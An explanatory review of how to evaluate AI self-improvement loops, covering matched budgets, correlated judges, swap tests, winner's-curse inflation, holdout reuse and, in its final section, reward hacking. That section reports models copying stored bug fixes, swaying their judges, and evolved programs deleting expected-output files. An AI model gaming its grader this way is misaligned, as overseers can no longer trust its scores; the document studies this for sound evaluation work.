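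*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) makes this comparison for seven ways of prompting a model to reason, including planning first, criticising and rewriting an answer, and debating with copies of itself. Mirzaei tested small open models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. He counted every token (word fragment) that a method generated, then worked out how accurate the most common answer would be among independent attempts using the same total number of tokens. He generated one set of 16 answers per question and drew smaller groups from it to plot the whole curve of accuracy against tokens used.

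None of the 36 comparisons showed a method reliably beating repeated attempts. Ten showed a method doing reliably worse, though only two remained reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. All ten involved a model inspecting its own output. The cleanest test compared having the model pick the best of eight answers with having the evaluator take the most common of the same eight. For the smallest model, taking the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on one benchmark and 11.3 on the other. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was at most 2 points and could have been chance, but rewriting answers still did worse than repeated attempts. Much larger models may behave differently. These methods also keep nothing after each question, so the result concerns extra thinking rather than lasting learning.

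One of the methods, Reflexion, has the model check its own answer and retries only if the model marks it wrong. The smallest model marked all its answers right, so Reflexion never retried, and it scored well for its cost because it made only one attempt per question. An evaluator should log whether the mechanism under test was ever triggered.

Giving the baseline the same budget as the new method can overturn a positive result. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating scientific ideas, an agent with a closed feedback loop scored 5.55, and a single run of the plain agent scored 5.31. The best of three plain runs, which together used the same budget as the loop, scored 6.10, so the researchers concluded that they could not credit the loop's design for the gain. However, they chose the best run by the same score they then reported, which favored the baseline. Rescoring the chosen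 ideas with a fresh judge would show how much of the baseline's 0.55-point lead was luck.

The simplest way to use up a training compute budget is to show the model the same data again. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares a method for getting more out of a fixed collection of documents with two baselines. One is a model that reads the collection 20 times, which shows what the compute achieves by itself. The other is a model with access to as many different documents as possible, which shows how much there was to gain.

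Designers also need to say which budget they have matched, because two loops that each make 100 proposals may use very different numbers of tokens. Equal budgets for the finished systems support a claim about those systems, but a claim about the loop that produced them needs equal budgets for search or training. Whether the loop was worth running depends on the total resources used, including those spent on failed candidates and human repairs.

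### People as the standard

Human scores don't rule out any of these explanations, because a system can beat every person in the comparison group without learning anything. But if people without special training can do a task, the information provided is enough to do it, and low scores are less likely to come from broken questions. Human scores also set a practical standard when the system is meant to take over people's work. *AI4AI-Bench* leaves out human experts because it only tests whether the agent's code beats the existing code.

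### What 114 studies compared

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* is mainly a census of how researchers test systems for recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements help it make further ones. It covers papers posted by 17 October 2026 that mention the term in their title or abstract. Of 173 records, 114 described a working loop, tested it and claimed an improvement. Ninety of those called their own system recursively self-improving, and the rates below refer to these 90.

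The census distinguishes five claims. An audit is an evaluation that does not affect the loop's choices, and an improver is the part of a system that proposes changes.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies reporting the key evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | Audited gain over the starting system on held-out tasks, with an independent grader and equal evaluation budgets | 54 of 90 (60%) tested on tasks unused for selection |
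| Accumulation | Audited scores for each round on a fixed set of tasks | 27 of the 45 claiming it (60%) |
| Repeatability | Two or more audited reruns of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver | An earlier and a later improver, applied to the same starting system with the same budget | 4 of the 26 claiming it (15%) |
| Compounding | Repeated comparisons of that kind, showing growing gains, with total cost | Not measured |

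A study needs evidence only for the claims it makes. A loop with a fixed improver can produce better products round after round, in every rerun, and many useful systems work this way. But scores from inside the loop are a poor guide to whether improvements accumulate. In one study of heart-signal analysis, the error rate on the loop's own feedback set fell from 40% to 21% over three rounds, but the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third.

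Of the 90 studies, 87% compared their system with a baseline, but only 37% gave both the same budget, and 19% included a control such as shuffled feedback. Reruns may be rare because they take a lot of compute. A shuffled-feedback control also requires another run of the loop, whereas testing on unused tasks mostly requires setting some aside at the start.

The 60% figure for a better product is probably too high. An AI assistant coded the studies first, and a person then independently coded a random sample of 30. The two disagreed 177 times, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of those cases. In the checked sample, only 45% of the self-described recursive systems were tested on unused tasks, and 14% had audited reruns. The census also misses any experiments that papers don't report, and it covers only work that uses the phrase.

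### Judges that share mistakes

Held-out tasks do not make an audit independent if its grader makes the same mistakes as the one that guided the loop. Another proposition in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates the effect. Let b be the development judge's systematic error for a given system, and let λ be the share of that error that the audit judge repeats. If the rest of the audit's error averages out to zero, the audit overstates the true gain by

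λ × E[b(final system) − b(starting system)],

where E is the average over possible runs of the loop.

Suppose a model judge scores the shop's replies to complaints and gives long replies 10 points too many. The loop learns to write long replies. If the audit judge overscores long replies by half as much, λ is 0.5 and the audit overstates the improvement by 5 points, even on new complaints.

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a λ of zero. In one study that the census paper describes, a model trained against its own judge, and its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and so did a strict panel of three.

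A designer can estimate λ only with a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, such as a program that tests the property, experts with a known rate of agreement, or a fixed set of labelled examples. The reference should cover replies written after the loop has run, since those are the ones that exploit the judge's preferences. If a system's own grader is on the audit panel, reporting the result with and without that grader is an easy check. In one such case, an AI system for writing proofs scored higher than a version designed by people when its own grader was on the panel, but without that grader it scored 4.03 and the human design 4.08.

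### The swap test

Better grading can't by itself show that a loop's improver has gotten better, because the system it works on also changes as the loop runs. The census paper gives an example in which any improver adds 0.1 to a system in state A and 0.8 to one in state B. The loop uses its early improver on A and its later one on B, so the later improver produces a larger gain even though it is no better.

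| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (never tried) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (never tried) | 0.8 |

Someone who saw only the run would conclude that the improver had become eight times better, although the two improvers are identical. The paper's remaining proposition generalises the example to any case where the state of the system always determines which improver works on it. No amount of data from ordinary runs can then separate the two effects. Matching the starting scores doesn't help, because A and B can have the same score and still differ in how easy they are to improve.

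In a swap test, the evaluator gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of the same system and the same budget, then audits what each produces. In the MetaRSI study, the original improver added 4.9 points to a released system and the updated one added 7.2. The result can depend on the underlying model. When a system called STOP rewrote its own improver, the new version was better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

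Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, but only four ran this one with matched budgets. Seven compared a full run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. That shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile overall, but not that the later improver is better, because the two runs soon reach different states.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares agents carefully. Each agent gets a fixed dollar budget that covers both its tokens and the cost of running its solutions. Agents are selected on a different score from the one they see while working, so they can't optimise the selection score directly. Even with these precautions, the comparison between a discovered agent and one designed by people ended in a near-tie, and with three runs on each side, it could have missed a small advantage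 for either.

### One success or consistent success

If an agent succeeds on half of its attempts, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 6% chance of succeeding all four times. Requiring only one success makes sense for problems where failures do little harm and a checker can pick out the right answer, such as proving a theorem. Consistency matters more when an agent serves a shop's customers, because they see every mistake.

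*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and across the variants. One of the weaker models scored only 19% on this stricter measure, although it succeeded at least once on nearly every group.

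Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and these figures don't describe easy questions in general. The gap between the two ways of counting is more informative than either score.

Single-try accuracy also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A model that fails 3% of the time at random gets 20 answers in a row right only 54% of the time. Another might always fail the same 3% of tasks and pass the rest. Both score 97%, but a designer could send the tasks the second model fails to a person.

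Requiring success on every attempt penalises agents that learn between attempts. An agent that fails a task once, learns from the failure and then succeeds three times gets no credit under a rule that requires four successes out of four. In *Learning on the Job*, all three Mistral conditions scored 3.1% by that rule. Tablan and colleagues therefore also report how often a success was followed by another on the next attempt, which was 88% with experience and 65% with instruction. A designer could instead freeze the agent after training and require consistent success from then on.

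### Setting the pass mark

To show that it has learned, a system must beat the strongest relevant baseline by more than chance would explain. Whether it is good enough to use is a separate question that depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose the shop's staff sort 98% of messages correctly at $0.20 each, a misfiled message costs $1 to correct, and the agent costs almost nothing to run. Staff sorting then costs $0.22 per message including corrections, so the agent is cheaper if it gets more than 78% right. If a misfiled message costs $4, the agent must get more than 93% right to be cheaper. The learning agent gets 78% right, so it would break even when a mistake costs $1 but be far too unreliable when a mistake costs $4.

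An upper reference helps designers avoid setting an impossible target. On the banking tasks, the best models in earlier tests succeeded only about 40% of the time even when researchers put the necessary documents directly into the prompt, so a designer who required 90% would have rejected every system. A system can exceed this reference if it gets more help. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 49% on its fourth attempts with instruction, which gave it the correct actions for tasks it had failed. Those actions are more direct help than the documents, so a fair pass mark for that condition would have to be higher.

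## Sample size, repeated testing and acceptance rules

To show that a system beat its baseline by more than chance, an evaluator has to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. That difference can be larger in a learning loop than in a single test, because keeping the highest scorer favours lucky candidates even when the grader marks every answer correctly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

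### Luck in the winning score

Hu and Tang work out how large the effect should be. Suppose a loop compares K rewrites of an instruction with the current version on the same n test items, with a mark of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The measured advantage of rewrite k is

d_k = (1/n) × Σ [r_k(i) − r_0(i)],

where r_k(i) is the rewrite's mark on item i and r_0(i) is the current version's. Items that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing. If exactly one of the two is right on a share q of all possible items, and the rewrite's true advantage is Δ, then the variance of d_k on fresh items is

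v / n, where v = q − Δ².

A rewrite that fixes 6% of the mail-order shop's messages and breaks 4% has a q of 0.10, a Δ of 0.02 and a v of about 0.1. On 40 messages, the standard error of its measured advantage is 5 percentage points. Testing each version on a different set of 40 would roughly double the standard error, because one set might be easier than the other.

The error in d_k has two parts:

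d_k = Δ_k + c + η_k.

All the rewrites share the error c because they are tested on the same items and compared with the same current version. If the current version happens to do well on these items, all the rewrites look worse than they are. The separate error η_k affects only rewrite k, so it can change which rewrite scores highest. Its variance is v_s/n, where v_s is half the per-item variance of the difference between two rewrites. In Hu and Tang's experiments, v_s was between 44% and 60% of v.

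Now let the rewrites' true advantages vary with a standard deviation of s, and assume that all these quantities are independent and normally distributed. The measured advantages then spread around their average with a standard deviation of σ, where σ² = s² + v_s/n. The highest of K normal draws lies on average κ_K standard deviations above the mean, with κ equal to 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The winner therefore leads the average rewrite by σ × κ_K. A share s²/σ² of that lead is real and the rest is luck, so the winner's expected overstatement is

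(1 − s²/σ²) × σ × κ_K.

The shared error drops out because it averages zero on fresh items.

If v is 0.1, half of it is separate, and four rewrites are equally good, then s is zero and the formula reduces to 1.03 × √(0.05/n). The winner's score is then too high by an average of 5.8 points with 16 items, 2.9 with 64 and 1.4 with 256. With sixteen rewrites instead of four, the error on 16 items rises to 9.9 points. If the rewrites do differ in quality and s is 5 points, the winner of four leads the average rewrite by 7.7 points on 16 items, of which 3.4 are real and 4.3 are luck. Picking the winner is still worthwhile, but its score is a poor estimate of its quality.

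A gate that accepts only positive results adds to the bias. With 16 items and a v of 0.1, the standard error is 7.9 points. A rewrite that is truly 7.9 points worse than the current version will still score higher about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured difference is too high by 12.1 points on average, so the log shows a gain of about 4 points for a change that lowers the true score by about 8.

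All this applies to a first decision on fresh items. Once a loop reuses its items, the current version has usually won an earlier comparison partly by luck, and later rewrites have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It works like a hidden threshold that may keep out good changes as well as bad ones.

### Inflation in complete runs

Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses and tests for their main study before the first run. Small Qwen2.5 models ran the loop for 20 generations. The simplest version of the loop used greedy acceptance, which accepts any new instruction that scores higher than the current one. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and each loop ran eight times. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so changing the size of the selection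 set changed only the scoring. Hu and Tang measured the real gain on another 600 items.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The fall in inflation was statistically significant everywhere except on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but required 16 times as many test runs. On Banking77 there was little to gain. The loops with 16 items raised their selection scores by 12.5 points, but their final instructions were no better than the original ones.

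Good rewrites are also rare after the first generation. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items. On TREC, at least 75% of first-generation rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. In later generations, only 4% to 39% improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. At that stage the loop is choosing mostly among harmful changes, and 16 items are often too few to identify them.

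Hu and Tang tested their formula by estimating the quality of typical proposals from a pilot, then predicting how much the gains from changes accepted in the first generation would be overstated. With 16 items, the prediction was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. Some individual settings had large errors, such as Banking77, where the prediction was 7.0 and the observed value was 12.9. When the current version was a past winner, gains from newly accepted changes were overstated by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted for fresh items. This is consistent with lock-in, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

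The same problem affects two published prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites a program's instruction after examining its failures, scores promising candidates on one fixed validation set, and returns the one that scores highest. With 16 validation items, the measured gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the measured gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best programs, it showed gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. MIPROv2 draws up a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. On Banking77 with 16 items, it returned programs that scored 5 points better than the original on validation but were actually 1.6 points worse. The bias is in the validation scores that the optimisers use to choose programs. The GEPA paper reports results from separate test sets, so its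 published results don't have this bias.

More validation items didn't always improve the result. At a budget of 1,000 test runs, GEPA gained about 19 points on TREC whether it had 16, 64 or 256 items, because a larger set left less of the budget for new candidates. With 256 items, it had found only three new candidates. MIPROv2 tried about the same number of instructions with 16 items as with 256, and its gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points to 11.4 with the larger set, which took 16 times as many test runs.

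### Stricter acceptance rules

If most proposals are harmful and the test is noisy, a gate should apparently demand more than a positive difference. Suppose proposals have an average true effect of μ, which is negative, and the errors of different candidates are independent. The threshold that gives the best expected result for a single decision is then

τ = −μ × (v/n) / s².

If s is 5 points, v is 0.1, and proposals are on average 5 points worse than the current version, a proposal should have to beat the current version by 12.5 points on 16 items but by only 0.8 points on 256 items.

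Hu and Tang tested rules of this kind on isolated decisions, each with fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. A gate calibrated on a pilot did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. About half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

The advantage disappeared in complete runs. With 16 reused items, the calibrated gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). A rule that chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, which could easily be due to chance. A conventional significance test at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, reducing the gain by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Lock-in may partly explain this, because a loop whose current version has a lucky score already accepts fewer changes.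 In a small exploratory comparison, Hu and Tang gave a loop 64 fresh items in every generation. It accepted twice as many changes as a loop that reused its items but gained 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for the other loop, although it also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reports a much better result for a strict rule. PACE treats each acceptance decision as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the test items one at a time. If only the candidate is right, the stake grows by half, and if only the current version is right, it shrinks by half. Otherwise the stake stays the same. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair, so the expected stake never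 exceeds 1 and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds whenever the test stops, so stopping early doesn't weaken it.

The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models and 40 reused test items, with another 120 to check each accepted change. In one set of runs, Shawn planted a harmful instruction that the loop could remove. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the check. PACE made only the one useful change. In another set, no substantial improvement was possible. Greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run, nearly all of them useless, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about where it started.

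Much of the contrast with Hu and Tang comes from the size of the available improvement. Removing the planted instruction raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 57 points, which almost any test would detect, and an ordinary paired test did just as well as PACE. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE only 14. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 loops reached their final gains through several smaller steps. PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, which 16 items rarely provide. The two studies also count different things, and a strict gate can greatly reduce the number of bad changes without improving the final system if it also rejects some good ones. There is strong evidence that greedy acceptance makes useless changes, but weaker evidence that it leaves a model worse than it started. Hu and Tang saw such a loss on Banking77 in three exploratory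 runs, but it did not recur in the eight planned ones.

PACE's 5% limit covers one candidate at a time, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept up to five on average. The limit also assumes that the candidate does not depend on the test items. A loop breaks that assumption when it writes new candidates in response to earlier results on the same items, or picks the best of several before applying the test.

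### Revealing less about the test set

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that the danger of reusing a test set depends on how much information about it the earlier results reveal. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead an analyst to at most 1,024 different next candidates. If each of those candidates has a one-in-a-million chance of a badly misleading result, the chance for the one the analyst actually tests is at most about one in a thousand. Full scores reveal much more, since a single score out of 2,000 can carry as much information as 11 yes-or-no answers.

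Their reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, therefore answers as many questions as it can without using the test set's own score. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a candidate's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, after adding a little random noise.
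3. If the difference is below the threshold, the answer is the training score.
4. If it is above, the answer is the holdout score plus some noise, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

With a threshold of about 3 points, a candidate that scores 90% in training and 89% on the holdout set gets the answer 90%. One that scores 95% and 88% gets an answer near 88% and uses up one unit of the budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues' theorem gives a very conservative bound on the size needed. For 100 questions, a budget of ten and answers within 5 points (with 95% confidence), its constants require about 55 million holdout items. That many are sufficient, and far fewer may work in practice, but the theorem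 guarantees nothing for a holdout set of a few hundred.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a set step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the best published error is 20% and the step is 1 point, a submission with 19.4% error leaves the leaderboard at 20%, while one with 18.6% moves it to 19%. A variant sets the step automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

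Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that exploits exact scores. A team submits many random guesses at a list of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote for each label. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, the vote should score about 61% on the public leaderboard but still only 50% on other labels. In their simulation of the attack, an ordinary leaderboard soon became very misleading, but the Ladder's bias stayed small. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's can grow with the square root.

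Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same reasoning to self-improvement loops. With their method, REUSE, the part of the system that proposes changes learns only which candidate the gate accepted, if any. Before round t, after p acceptances among K candidates per round, there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds. REUSE divides an overall error limit α among all the comparisons that could arise, so each one gets

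α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)].

With four candidates and an α of 5%, the error probability of each first-round comparison is limited to 1 in 320. By round 10, after two acceptances, there are 576 possible histories and the limit is 1 in 61 million. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows much more slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of that limit. When the versions differ on 10% of 2,000 test items, it rises from about 2.5 points to 4.3. If the test set is fresh at the start and nothing leaks from it beyond the decisions, there is a 95% probability that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement.

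Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop in which a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds. They tested accepted changes on 50,000 unused examples to see whether the changes had really helped. The table gives the results of 30 runs with 2,000 test items.

| Acceptance rule | Final gain (points) | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs |
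|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% split equally over the run | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues call the rule in the second row "PACE-style", but it is a conventional test on a fixed number of items, without PACE's betting or early stopping. The equal split is very strict from the first round, while REUSE allows more error early, when large improvements are easiest to find. This probably explains why REUSE did so much better. With 10,000 items, every rule in the table ended between 6.90 and 7.23 points.

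REUSE eliminated false acceptances but did not produce a better classifier than greedy acceptance, so this study's finding on final performance agrees with Hu and Tang's. REUSE does make each accepted change trustworthy, which matters if someone has to review, deploy or explain it. However, it needs a large test set. With 16 items, even the first-round test would require at least ten wins and no losses.

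### Why reused benchmarks often hold up

Sun and colleagues note that benchmark reuse often causes less overfitting than in the theoretical worst case, where thousands of researchers tuning their models on the same test set make its scores meaningless. They cite 2019 studies by Recht and colleagues on the image collection ImageNet and by Roelofs and colleagues on Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt had earlier found little overfitting in a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs. Because of this, the rankings barely changed when they rescored its 1,785 submissions with the Ladder, which is designed to prevent overfitting.

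One reason is that worst-case theory has to cover analysts who try to extract the hidden labels, as in the majority-vote attack, and most analysts don't try to. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Another reason is that competing models tend to resemble one another. The best entries in the photo contest failed on roughly the same items, and in Hu and Tang's formula, errors that all candidates share can't change which one wins.

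These test sets are also large. The photo contest's public leaderboard used 3,600 items. In the forest-cover experiment, greedy acceptance chose from up to 1,600 candidates per run, but the final inflation was only 0.43 points with 2,000 items. The ImageNet and Kaggle results therefore don't justify trusting a loop that tests an agent on 16 or 40 tasks.

### Planning the test

A designer can start by measuring the noise. To do this, the designer runs the current version and a few typical rewrites on perhaps 100 items and records the mark for each item. The share of items that exactly one of two versions gets right estimates v. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the designer should also run the current version twice, because two runs of the same instruction will disagree on some items, which is also noise.

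The size of the selection set then depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For a single comparison at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of Δ, the required number of items is about

n = 6.2 × v / Δ².

With a v of 0.1, this is about 62 items for an improvement of 10 points, 250 for 5 points and 1,550 for 2 points. Choosing the best of several candidates, or reusing the items, requires more. If the budget can't cover that many, a small selection set may still guide the search well enough, as it did for GEPA on TREC, but its score can't be used to report progress.

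Designers should fix the acceptance rule before the run and check that good changes can pass it. A simulation with candidates of known quality takes minutes, and would have exposed the flaw in the robot study's rule, which required a change to rescue 60% of failures even when only one or two were on record. Greedy acceptance is a reasonable default when a bad change is easy to undo and only the final result matters. When each acceptance has consequences, a rule like REUSE is worth the larger test set it needs.

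Whatever the acceptance rule, the reported gain should come from items that were not used in the run. Hu and Tang compared several ways of estimating the gain for 151 loops that had selected on 16 items. The true gain averaged 6.2 points, and the typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra test runs | Average bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
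| The loop's own selection scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection scores corrected for luck with the formula | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items takes a tenth as much testing as the loop itself and removes the average bias. This is enough to expose a case like GEPA's, where a reported gain of 25 points was really about 2. But with a typical error of 5.7 points, it can't distinguish a real gain of 6 points from no gain, and it can't rank two versions a few points apart. According to Hu and Tang, that takes a few hundred items.

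The mail-order shop kept 400 messages. If v is 0.1, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the agent's gain of 8 points is almost certainly real, while its one-point lead over nine repeated answers could easily be chance. With 64 messages, the standard error would be 4 points, and even the 8-point gain would be borderline. The shop can use these messages for an unbiased report only once. If the staff adjust the loop after a disappointing result and test again on the same 400, those messages become part of the selection set.

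## How learners come to exploit their graders

More test items reduce the role of luck in a winning score, but they don't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. At the mail-order shop, a reply that lists all six folders earns the point no matter how many messages are in the test. A learner can exploit such a fault without knowing about it. Once it triggers the fault by accident, the loop keeps that behavior because it scored well.

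If one attempt in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives full marks, a training run with 10,000 attempts will trigger it about ten times. Group Relative Policy Optimization weights rare successes especially heavily. If only one of eight attempts at a task succeeds, it gets a weight of 2.65 in the update, compared with 1 for each success when half of them succeed. On a task that the model can't yet solve, the one success may well be the exploit. The update then makes the exploit more likely in later attempts, and those that use it also get full marks.

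### Four ways to pass without doing the task

| Mechanism | How the learner earns its score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score omits something that matters | By satisfying the check and neglecting the rest | Reporting invented accuracy figures to a checker that only confirms there are figures |
| The answer is reachable | By finding a stored solution and copying it | Copying a bug fix from the project's own history |
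| The grader can be altered | By changing the tests or the data they use | Deleting the file that contains the correct output |
| A judging model can be swayed | By giving answers the judge likes, right or wrong | Adopting phrases that the judge associates with good work |

The robot's approach skill exploited an omission in its grader by stopping on the surface of the sphere that the grader counted as "reachable." *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents on several kinds of task at once, describes models that exploited answers left within their reach. They recovered bug fixes from version histories and copied missing code from leftover build files and duplicate source folders, in both training and evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a self-improving agent raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding phrasing that suited its judge. The scores alone were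 not enough to distinguish this from real improvement.

A grader's bias can also be accidental and fairly harmless. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI built a reward model, which scores answers during training, to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained with it began to mention them. OpenAI used those models' answers to train later models, which then mentioned the creatures too.

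### Variants of Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional variant, or winner's curse, selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. In the extremal variant, selection reaches unusual cases where the ordinary relationship between score and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between score and goal, like a teacher who changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

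These variants don't match the four mechanisms one to one. When a grader omits a quality, the failure is usually extremal, because ordinary work that scores well also has that quality, and the two separate only when the learner optimizes hard for the score. Altering the grader is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a causal subtype. Copying a reachable answer is also best understood as causal, since it bypasses the problem-solving ability that the score normally depends on. A swayed judge may fail because the answers no longer resemble those it was built to assess, which is extremal, or because the learner is targeting its weaknesses.

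Any of these mechanisms can become adversarial when the score is also the learner's reward. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. The comparison fits a model that reasons about its grader better than it fits a blind search, which can exploit the same fault but has no goals.

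### Why hard tasks fill with false successes

Even a grader that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false passes if real successes are rare enough. Let s be the share of attempts that truly succeed and f the share of failed attempts that pass anyway. If every true success passes, the share of passes that are false is

(1 − s) × f / [s + (1 − s) × f].

With f fixed at 1%, the results are:

| Attempts that truly succeed | Passes that are false |
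|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

In 100,000 attempts at the hardest tasks, 100 succeed and about 999 of the rest pass by mistake. The grader is as accurate as before, but there are now far more failures for every success. To keep false passes below 10% of all passes, it could accept only about one failed attempt in 9,000.

Training can also raise f. If exploitation increases f from 1% to 3% on tasks with a true success rate of 2%, the false share rises from 33% to 60%. Flawed tasks worsen the problem because an honest solution may be unable to pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team's study of rewards for coding agents, found that poor-quality tasks were much more common among those a model never solved. Some tests in its data required a typo that the instructions hadn't mentioned.

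### Early cases

Researchers who evolve simulated creatures and programs encountered three of the four mechanisms long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects their accounts. In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved tall bodies and fell over. In another experiment, neural networks had to learn which foods were poisonous, but safe and poisonous items always alternated, so the networks could answer correctly by following the order instead of recognizing the foods.

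GenProg, a system that evolved fixes for faulty code, exploited two more grader faults. When asked to repair a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In a different experiment, one of its candidates deleted the files that held the correct outputs, after which the grader gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. Random variation and selection were enough to produce these exploits, since none of these systems could plan to cheat.

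Learned judges came later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how far one could optimise against a reward model before the results got worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the true standard and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then either picked the best of n answers by the proxy's score or trained a model against the proxy. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed

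R = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers. At the best of about 24 million, the whole gain has gone.

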